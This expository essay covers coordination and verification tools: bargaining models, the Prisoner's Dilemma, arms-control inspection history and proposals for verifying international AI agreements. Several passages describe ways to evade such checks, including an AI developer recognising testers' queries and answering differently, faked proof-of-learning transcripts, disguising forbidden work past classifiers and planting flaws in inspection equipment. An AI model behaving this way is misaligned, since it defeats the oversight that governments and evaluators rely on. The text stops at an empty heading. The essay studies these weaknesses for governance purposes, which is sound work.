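# Coordination technologies that aid agreement without aiding manipulation

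## What blocks agreement, and which tools might help without aiding manipulation

Coordination technologies are devices, rules and procedures that help people, firms, states or computer programs to reach agreements and keep them. In escrow, for example, a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive, so neither trader has to trust the other. Arms inspections, sealed-bid auctions and some cryptographic proofs are other examples. These are structural tools, meaning that they help by changing what the parties can check, prove, hide or enforce, without needing to change anyone's mind about what is worth having.

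People also reach agreements through social-cognitive skill, the ability to model, predict and influence what others think and want. Good mediators and good swindlers both have this skill, which raises the question of whether structural tools could deliver the gains of cooperation with less risk of manipulation. Answering it requires knowing why deals fail.

### Why parties miss deals that both would prefer

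Before a war, both sides know that fighting will cost them something, and they could avoid that cost by agreeing to whatever settlement the war would end in. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked what stops them.

In James Fearon's toy example, two parties are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31. More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let p be side A's chance of winning, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and B. A prefers peace if its share is above p − a, and B prefers peace if A's share is below p + b. The range of deals that both prefer to war has width a + b, so it widens as war becomes more destructive.

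This assumes that the parties can divide the prize and do not enjoy gambling with their own survival. Fearon thinks most disputes meet both conditions, since side payments or a lottery can divide almost anything. Mafia families, for example, have apparently allocated construction contracts by lot. He also sets aside leaders driven by passion and leaders who profit from a war while others suffer the harm. This limits what structural tools can do, because better evidence or firmer promises would not deter a ruler who wants the war and escapes its harm. Fearon finds two obstacles to agreement for everyone else.

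One obstacle to agreement is private information, meaning facts relevant to the deal that one party knows and the other cannot see. Suppose each party in the $100 game is certain of victory. Each then values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both that much. Fully rational parties with the same facts should make the same forecast, so if both are this confident, at least one knows something the other does not. If they pooled their facts, they would again see divisions that both prefer to war.

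States don't share their private information because each also wants a better deal for itself. In Fearon's model, A seizes some territory, and B either accepts the loss or fights. If A knew how much B would accept losing, A would take exactly that and there would be no war. Asking B doesn't help, because if A took less from a B that called itself resolute, every B would call itself resolute and A would learn nothing. Announcements alone therefore leave the risk of war unchanged. Signals that burden the sender, such as mobilising troops, do carry information, because a bluffer is less willing to send them, but they can bring on the war they were supposed to prevent.

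In July 1914 the German foreign secretary told his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later Russia's foreign minister warned Germany, but the warning had little effect on the German government.

The 1904 war between Russia and Japan fits the model more closely. Russian leaders thought they were almost certain to win, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. According to Fearon, most historians think Japan's government would have compromised if Russia had. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims of strength, and Japan would have ruined its plan by explaining how it meant to win. This single case, based on historians' accounts, illustrates the model but doesn't test it. A useful tool would have had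 to let Japan prove its strength without revealing its plan.

### Promises that nobody can rely on

Parties who know everything about each other can still fail to agree. Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather they both lived quietly than fight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation, but they don't help here because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly is killed and can't retaliate.

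Armies face the same problem when striking first gives an advantage. In the $100 game, if a side that attacks without warning wins three times in four, a surprise attack is worth $75 − $20 = $55 to either side. Each side would then need at least $55 to keep the peace, which adds up to more than $100, so no peaceful split can hold by itself.

A shift in power does similar damage more slowly. In an example of Fearon's model with invented numbers, a territory yields one unit of value a year for ever, and both sides value each year's unit at nine tenths of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. A declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only a 30 per cent chance from next year on, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 2.

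- If it fights now, it can expect 7 − 2 = 5.
- If it waits, a war next year would bring it only 3 − 2 = 1. The rising state can therefore demand nine tenths of the yield for ever, because the remaining tenth is worth exactly 1.
- Even if the rising state hands over the entire first year's yield as a sweetener, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

So the declining state attacks. Yet a permanent split of 60 to 40 would have given it 6 and its rival 4, and the rival could expect less than 3 from the war. The rising state would sign such a treaty today, but nothing would hold it to the terms next year. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later more than it fears a later attack. The LessWrong forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's obstacles, hidden information and broken promises, to states racing towards superintelligent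 AI, and puts more weight on broken promises.

What the gunslingers and the declining state lack is a credible commitment: a promise or threat that the other side expects its maker to carry out, because breaking it is impossible or too costly. The Prisoner's Dilemma reduces the problem to four numbers. Two researchers, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, had colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. These are the payoffs that the documentation of Axelrod, a software library for tournaments of the game, sets out, with the row player's first:

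| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, if the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the other defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although both would rather have 3. Neither player is hiding anything, so no amount of talk or mutual understanding helps, as Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. A conditional commitment does help. If one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other cooperates, the other gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If the first player instead promised to cooperate unconditionally, the other would still earn more by defecting, 5 instead of 3.

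### Persuasion, deception, manipulation, coercion, collusion

A tool that removes one of these obstacles may still help someone do harm, and the kinds of harm need separating. Suppose a woman is selling a house with a new roof and a damp cellar. If she shows a buyer the roofer's invoice, she persuades him with reasons. If she tells him the cellar is dry, she deceives him. If she notices that he feels guilty about his children and keeps returning to how let down they would be, she manipulates him, perhaps without saying anything false. If she threatens to tell his employer about an old conviction unless he signs, she coerces him. If the only two bidders agree that one will stay away and they will share the saving, they collude against her.

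In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) define persuasion broadly as influence that a person can in theory resist. It includes rational persuasion, which appeals to evidence and argument, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents the facts. They treat deception, the planting of false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. They admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound evidence about health and shame the client about his body in the same session.

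Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and gives counterexamples to each. A teenager nagging for a phone, for instance, can be manipulative without tricking anyone. For judging tools, the useful definition is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Leaving out open nagging matters little here, because cryptographic protocols don't make anyone better at it.

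A contrast from the philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the encyclopedia, is more helpful here. He says that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation perverts the way the person reaches decisions. Structural tools mostly affect options and evidence. A binding contract removes the option of walking away unpunished, and a device that can make a promise binding can often do the same for a threat. The natural misuse of commitment devices is therefore coercion, so showing that they aren't manipulative doesn't answer the harder objection, that they can be used to coerce.

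Tools that handle evidence are more exposed to manipulation, because a speaker can mislead people with carefully chosen true facts. The encyclopedia cites evidence that patients choose an operation more readily when told it has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told it has a 10 per cent death rate. Both figures are accurate, so fact-checking would not catch a surgeon who picks the one that suits him.

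Dafoe and colleagues define coercion as trying to get something from another by threats or force. It isn't always wrong. They observe that a legal contract works because each party submits in advance to punishment for breach, and this consent separates it from extortion. Collusion, which is cooperation among some parties that harms outsiders, is harder to pin down. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's course page *Back-fire Risks*, no clear-cut technical distinction separates it from cooperation in general. Two firms that share a safety procedure may use the same protocol as two firms that fix a price, with only the effect on outsiders differing.

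### The question in cooperative AI, and three tests for a tool

The search for tools that favour agreement over abuse grew directly out of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which proposed cooperation as a field of AI research in its own right. The paper also raised the concern that this research could help the wrong people. An agent that understands others well enough to cooperate with them also understands their weaknesses. An agent that learns to send messages others accept as honest, and to spot dishonest ones, has also learnt skills that help it deceive. The ability to make binding commitments makes threats credible as well as promises.

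Section 5.4 of the paper therefore discusses which capabilities are disproportionately useful for cooperation as opposed to coercion. For honest communication, it suggests trusted mediators, reputation systems, trusted hardware that can verify observations, and norms against lying. For commitment, it suggests multilateral mechanisms such as legal contracts. The paper offers no proof for any of these and hedges them with "plausibly" and "perhaps". The case for contracts is presumably that a contract takes effect only when every party signs, and a victim has no reason to agree to his own extortion. This consent requirement protects only the signatories.

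The same passage also names "cheap talk", communication that takes nothing to send and commits nobody to anything, because an agent can ignore a channel that does not benefit it. This is the least convincing item, because a listener has to notice that the channel is doing harm before she can decide to ignore it, and good manipulation keeps her from noticing.

Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin outlined a research programme on this question in the Cooperative AI Foundation's seminar *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (2022). They argued that the foundation, whose mission is to improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI, should concentrate on skills that robustly improve social welfare and avoid those that are "dangerously dual-use". They called this "differential progress on cooperative intelligence" and argued that recognising it requires a rigorous way to define and measure it,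 though their own definitions and measures were at an early stage. The idea comes from differential technology development, which means speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones, such as developing seat belts before fast cars. It is not yet clear what this would look like in cooperative AI, according to the foundation's course page, and people disagree about whether it means building structural tools before social skills.

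The worry divides into three questions, which one can ask of any tool.

1. Does building it make anyone better at manipulating? A team that trains a negotiating program to read its counterparts has produced a general skill at reading people. A team that builds a tamper-proof sensor has mostly learnt about sensors.
2. Can someone use the finished tool to manipulate? A seller with ten inspection reports, nine of them bad, can use an unforgeable certificate to prove that the tenth is genuine. The better the certificate, the more the buyer will trust it.
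3. Does it enable other harms, such as coercion or collusion?

A single tool can do well on one question and worse on another. A rating system for traders does well on the first, because building it teaches its makers little about exploiting people's weaknesses. It does less well on the second, because traders can fake reviews. Dafoe and colleagues give evidence against it on the third. They list reputation systems among the aids to honest communication, but two pages earlier they name the dark web's reputation systems among the mechanisms that help criminals cooperate.

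## Verification: checking that an agreement is kept

Fearon's two gunslingers could both put their guns away if each could see that the other had done so. Verification, which means using evidence to check that a party did what it agreed to do, lets them see this. It can work even if the men don't like or understand each other.

Most verification goes through five steps. North Korea went through all of them with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material into bombs.

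1. Declaration: in 1992 North Korea reported its nuclear material to the agency, including about 90 grams of plutonium.
2. Inspection or measurement: inspectors visited its sites and took samples.
3. Detection: the samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted.
4. Judgement: the agency asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the agency's board found it in breach of its obligations.
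5. Response: the board reported the breach to the UN Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply and imposed no penalty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme for eight years, but in 2006 North Korea tested a bomb.

The checking worked in this case, but the response failed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, also treat enforcement as separate from verification. They add that a state that is cheating may turn inspectors away, and that nuclear rules presume a state that does this has something to hide.

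### How many checks, and how large a penalty

Suppose that a fraction f of a party's work is illicit. An inspector picks n items at random and recognises an illicit one when she sees it. Each check misses with probability 1 − f. If the picks are independent, all of them miss with probability (1 − f)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f = 1% and n = 300, the chance that every check misses is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspector catches the cheat about 95% of the time. Three hundred checks work as well for ten million items as for a hundred thousand, provided that 1% of them are illicit. The cheat can make detection harder by reducing f. At 0.1%, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks for the same 95% chance. If the cheat keeps all the illicit work somewhere the inspector never samples, no number of checks will find it.

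By the same arithmetic, repeated checks can hurt honest parties. If each check wrongly flags a lawful item 1% of the time, 300 checks on an honest party will raise at least one false alarm about 95% of the time. Someone therefore has to judge whether an alarm is real before anyone acts on it.

Whether detection deters depends on what follows. Let G be the gain from cheating undetected and L the loss if caught, both compared with keeping the agreement, and let q be the probability of detection. Cheating then brings (1 − q)G − qL on average. Compliance pays at least as well when that sum is zero or less, which means when

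q ≥ G/(G + L).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects in secret earns 5 instead of 3, so G = 2. If the other player finds out and defects too, the first defector earns 1 instead of 3, so L = 2. Detection has to be at least 50% likely, which takes 69 checks at f = 1%. If the gain were nineteen times the loss, the threshold would be 95% and the inspector would need 299 checks. If the other player does not respond to cheating, L is zero, the threshold is 100%, and no sampling scheme can reach it.

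The first state to build superintelligent AI might be beyond punishment, so the gain G from cheating might look enormous. Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute this in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that racing raises the risks of war, loss of control of the system, and a dangerous concentration of power inside the winning state. They also argue that each state prefers mutual restraint to a race and will race only if it believes that others will. If so, a state does not benefit from cheating on a partner that keeps its word, even if nobody notices, and verification only has to reassure each state that the others are complying. That conclusion requires governments to believe in all these dangers. A government that thinks it can win safely still has a large G, and only near-certain detection would deter it.

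### What arms inspectors achieved

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors from the other side watched. Each also kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. Violations were easy to judge because the ban covered the whole class, so even one missile broke the treaty. But the inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, and Russia denied it, inspectors no longer had the right to check. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

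New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Up to ten of these could be at bases with deployed weapons, where the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried and the inspectors chose one missile to check. If a tenth of the missiles had carried extra warheads, ten such checks would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one. That is weak for a single year, but the chance rises over several years, and satellites provided some monitoring between inspections. The two sides carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 because its text allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021.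 Its expiry ended the last binding limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals and the right to inspect them.

The IAEA's worst failure was missing a large secret enrichment programme in Iraq, part of which was at Tuwaitha, a complex its inspectors had been visiting all along. They learnt of the programme only after the Gulf War, because until 1991 they had mostly checked the material that states declared. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared places, but binds only the states that accept it.

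### Proposals for AI agreements

Inspectors can recognise a missile on sight, but a computer that trains a harmful AI model looks just like one that trains a harmless model. Developers train a large model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that harmful and harmless models need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. This weakens Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian work. According to the *Summary* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), verifiers would want to know where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do.

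Yonaday Shavit's scheme for checking large training runs has three parts.

- On the chip, built-in software copies the weights in the chip's memory at random moments and records a hash of each copy. A hash is a short fingerprint that practically no other data would produce.
- At the data centre, the owner keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, its settings and intermediate copies of the weights. For every hash that an inspector finds, the owner must produce the transcript that led to it.
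- In the supply chain, governments record each chip's owner from the factory onwards, so that nobody can train on chips that the inspectors don't know about.

An inspector needs to find only one chip with an incriminating hash, so the sampling formula applies. Shavit assumed a world with ten million chips, each three times as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. A 90% chance of catching any training run of about 10^25 arithmetic operations within 30 days of its end would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021.

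The figure of 1,000 is an assumption that nobody has tested on this scale. The number of inspections also grows in proportion to the world's stock of computing power, so the agency would have to grow with it. A cheat would gain little by spreading a run over more months, because it would need fewer chips at a time but inspectors would draw samples in more months. Larger runs are much easier to catch. With ten million H100s in the world, finding every run the size of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 would take 2.4 million inspections a year, while finding runs 400 times larger would take about 6,000.

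Checking a transcript is harder than finding a hash, because repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the developer used. Shavit therefore adapts an earlier method called proof of learning. The inspector picks random pairs of neighbouring saved copies of the model, retrains only over the stretch between them, and checks that the result roughly matches the later copy. An exact match isn't possible because small hardware variations add up. To protect the developer's secrets, the checks run on a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, and the inspector learns only whether the checks passed.

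Researchers have produced fake transcripts that passed the original proof-of-learning check, and a state hiding a forbidden run might spend more on the fake than on the run. Shavit treats finding an efficient check that resists such fakes as an unsolved problem. His proposal still gives the inspector some advantages, because the developer has to hand over its transcript without knowing which tests the inspector will run, and an agreement could require it to submit a hash of its data and settings before training starts. The hash requirement doesn't suit training in which the system generates its data as it goes.

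Even a perfect version would miss small training runs and would not stop anyone from copying a dangerous model once it existed. It also depends on the most capable models continuing to need large training runs, and Shavit says researchers disagree about whether they will.

Baker and colleagues outline six layers of verification to avoid relying on any one method. Each layer could in principle confirm compliance by itself.

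| Layer | What it would examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Records of what each chip ran | A state may distrust the chip's supplier |
| Taps on the links between chips | Traffic, compared with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors for power use and the like | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems |
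| Whistleblower programmes | Staff reports of violations | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, signals and hacking | Adversarial, and hard for others to confirm |

A regime of this kind has to establish that declared work is what the owner claims, that it passes the required tests, that known data centres do nothing else, and that no hidden ones exist. A cheat will target whichever of these the verifier checks least well, so strong checks on the others don't help much. Adding layers that check the same point does help. Three independent layers that each catch half of all violations would together catch 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5%. But the six layers are unlikely to be fully independent, since a tight circle of loyal staff could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the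 interviews.

The paper draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been through formal peer review. It finds a plausible answer to every obstacle it identifies, but says people will probably be able to get round the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research advances considerably. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) analyses several possible agreements between states. It deliberately makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions so that its conclusions are more robust, according to a summary by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. One idea in the paper is a "digital perimeter", which records the traffic crossing the boundary of a computing cluster in a form that the owner can't later change.

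Human inspectors are still central to most of these designs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and only four include checks built into the chips.

### Which parts exist in 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor continuously. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), cloud companies can already measure how much computing a customer uses, but they mostly can't tell in detail what the customer is doing without seeing its private code or data.

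Sealed areas on chips, called trusted execution environments, might narrow this gap by running code privately and attesting to which code they ran. Nvidia documents such a feature for its H100 and B200 chips. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it examined offered the feature through the interfaces customers use to access their models. Network monitoring is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record a cluster's traffic, but gives only a schematic design.

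The first practical trials may come from trade policy. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and wants to know where they end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections, which are fairly well established, and a newer method that times a chip's replies to trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer. The paper presents export checks as a test bed for later AI agreements, though these methods show only where a chip is, and checking what it is computing is harder.

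The weak point of all these methods is coverage. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme needs, and that governments might never locate some of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise argues that the value of checking declared chips is limited by the share of the total stock that the checks cover. Users may also get forbidden work past an automatic classifier by disguising it as permitted work.

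### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" raised the question of pacing AI development, which no country wants to do alone. Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that verification would let both countries pace automated AI development "without having to naively trust one another", as it did with nuclear weapons. The nuclear record only partly supports this, because Russia suspended New START even though the treaty's verification methods still worked.

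In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The main difference is that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither quoted passage provides for inspection.

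Even an incident channel, which is a form of declaration, requires preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought that the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

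The subjects widened in November. Scott Bessent said before a further Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen that the dialogue would also cover good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the meeting he told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Even a written commitment would be hard to verify, because an inspector can count warheads but can't easily see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or just pressed a button.

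### Spying, staging and control

Building most verification tools, such as tamper-proof sensors, teaches little about how to influence people. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, also judge that most of this research would not advance AI capabilities, and they list it among the safer subjects for rivals to study together. Interviewing staff is the exception, because interrogation skills can be used on anyone. Better lie detection would help inspectors, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse it.

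A finished verification tool is easier to misuse. In June 1944 the SS admitted a delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross to the Theresienstadt ghetto. Beforehand they had made prisoners paint buildings and plant gardens, and had deported thousands of people to Auschwitz to make the ghetto look less crowded. The delegate went where his hosts led him, so he in effect checked nothing, and he wrote a favourable report. His neutrality made the deception more useful to the SS.

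Random choice by the inspector guards against this only if the inspected party can't tell when it is being inspected. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only while the tests ran. Baker and colleagues worry that a dishonest AI developer might similarly recognise an outside tester's queries and answer them differently. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a party that helps to build the checking equipment could plant a hidden flaw and later use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

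Inspection can also serve as cover for spying. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) went into Iraq in 1991 to eliminate its chemical, biological and long-range missile weapons, and supervised the destruction of about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. Iraq complained for years that the inspectors were spies. In January 1999 US officials acknowledged that American agents had worked undercover on the inspection teams. UNSCOM had left in December 1998, shortly before American and British bombing, and never returned. For nearly four years no UN inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded over stockpiles that investigators later concluded Iraq had largely destroyed in 1991.

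Narrower access reduces this risk. Bucknall and colleagues note that the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly over one another's territory, allows observers to use only agreed sensors with a set resolution. The observed country may inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. AI inspectors could accidentally learn about a data centre's security systems and their weaknesses, and some of what they saw might reveal military weakness. Trusted clusters and cryptographic proofs aim to show inspectors only whether the agreement is being kept. These methods would not settle the role of intelligence agencies, which Baker and colleagues count as a separate layer of verification. If an agreement relies on those agencies for some of its evidence, it can hardly promise that inspectors will have no connection to them.

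Equipment that monitors chips could also be used for coercion. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that some ways of verifying what chips compute could enable far-reaching monitoring and control of chips, and suggests allowing data to flow only for voluntary verification. The danger is greatest with chips that block forbidden work, because whoever decides what is forbidden can threaten to shut down a rival's computing. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would stop one government from using the power alone, but not a group of governments from using it together against an outsider.

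## When greater transparency obstructs agreement

Transparency is the extent to which one party's facts, plans or conduct are visible to others, and increasing it can prevent a deal. An inspector who comes to count missiles also sees the fences, the guards and the state of the roads, so the inspected party may fear that inspections will help an attacker. Negotiators who are being watched may posture for an audience at home. One side may learn how little the other would settle for. Parties who might have shared a risk may also lose their reason to do so if they learn beforehand how it will turn out.

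### Too little to catch a cheat, too much to be safe

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to spend less because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help their own side win a war. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why agreements are rare, because a state can let in as many inspectors as it takes to reassure its rival.

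In their model, state A watches state B, which might arm. In an example with invented numbers, the two dispute a territory that yields one unit of value a year for ever. Each year's unit is worth nine tenths of the one before, so the whole stream is worth 10. If they fight now, A can expect 6.5 and B can expect 2, and the war destroys 1.5. B can spend 0.09 a year on a secret weapons programme with a one in five chance of success each year. Once armed, B could get 6, leaving A with 4. If A waited a year before fighting, it could expect at most 1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 6.5) = 6.4, which is less than 6.5, so without a deal A attacks at once.

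In a deal, B does not arm and A gives it a larger share in return. A can offer B at most 1.5 more than B would get from war, because that is what peace saves. B loses this reward if A discovers the programme, or if the programme succeeds and everyone sees the weapons. Let t be the chance that A detects a year of secret work. Cheating gains B 0.9 × 0.2 × (6 − 2) − 0.09 = 0.63, but the expected loss of the reward is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8t) × 1.5. B keeps the deal if this loss is at least as large as the gain, which means t must be at least a third.

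Suppose satellites and spies would catch only 10% of secret work, so B has to admit inspectors. Suppose also that with every extra ten percentage points of detection, A learns something about B's defences that makes a war worth more to A and correspondingly less to B. A then wants more from any deal and has less to offer B, so deterring B from cheating takes a higher detection rate.

Inspection also makes it tempting for A to attack. B can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth −0.09 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2) = 2.43 to B. The years after this one are together worth 9 today, so a deal that satisfies B leaves A at most 9 − 2.43 = 6.57. A will keep its word only if an attack next year would bring it no more than 6.57 ÷ 0.9 = 7.3.

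| War value that moves to A per ten extra points of detection | Lowest detection rate that deters B | Highest rate at which A keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | no limit |
| 0.1 | 38% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 37% |

When 0.3 leaks, no detection rate makes a deal possible, and the two states lose the 1.5 that peace would have saved. Inspection creates a new version of Fearon's commitment problem, because A can't credibly promise not to use what it learns. When nothing leaks, a deal is possible however tempting it is to cheat. The model leaves out false alarms, though Coe and Vaynman think a modest number would change little. They show in an online appendix that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

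Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 and still obstructed inspectors. Drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, they argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so a thorough inspection had to cover both. The United States was meanwhile backing attempts to overthrow him. In captured recordings, his officials discuss whether the latest inspection request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

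Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. That goes further than the evidence, because a government that was trying to remove Saddam might not have settled for his disarmament.

The agreements between the two world wars fit the model better. The great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide from spies. They never agreed to limit aircraft or armies. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so checking would have required inspectors, and Britain refused them. The Admiralty admitted in 1932 that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Ministers feared that if France saw how little Britain had, it would stop believing Britain's guarantee to defend it against Germany.

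Negotiators of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty limited the sensitive information that inspections would reveal. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The later proposal gave inspectors access to only one missile plant and included a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

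The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off may not have caused all of that spending. Other factors also affect whether rivals agree. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

### Technologies that hide in plain sight

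The technology partly determines how much inspectors must see and how much else they learn. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by whether an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and industry use them. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Few obstacles (long-range missiles since 1970) | Limited inspection or none (warships, aircraft) |
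| **Military use hard to recognise** | Intrusive inspection (nuclear material) | Almost no agreements (cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970) |

Satellites show how a technology can move into the worst category. Early ones did little, and American intelligence could tell what they were for. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite could either repair or wreck it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, which failed three times, the Soviet side wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. Inspections might have settled the matter, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information inspectors would learn posed an unacceptable risk.

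Only five of the 29 cases fall into the worst category, and Vaynman and Volpe classified the cases themselves. The only agreement in that category, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification. Bad relations between the superpowers could also explain the failures to reach agreement on satellites, though the talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the thaw.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the same category, since a military system may differ from a civilian one only deep in its code, and armies and companies will use AI for almost everything. They suggest that states agree on how to use such technologies instead of which ones to possess. But then nobody can respond to a violation until the damage is done.

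Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they make an exception for projects to build superintelligence. Those would need the largest data centres, which satellites can already see, so outsiders would learn nothing new from monitoring them. Governments could also keep the computers that train superintelligence away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors of one would not see the other. Katzke and Futerman concede that the exception could disappear if developers learned to train superintelligence across many scattered sites or with much less computing power. Shavit's point that harmful and harmless models need the same hardware also counts against the exception.

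Visibility can also do harm when it reveals strength. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States might reassure rivals that it would not use advanced AI to destroy them. If rivals were certain that the United States would soon have overwhelming power, almost no promise would be enough, for the same reason that Fearon's declining state could not trust its rising neighbour. If they doubt that such power is possible, or that the United States will get it or want to use it against them, a modest reassurance may keep them from attacking first. Transparency would, however, calm rivals who overestimate the American lead.

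### Negotiating in front of an audience

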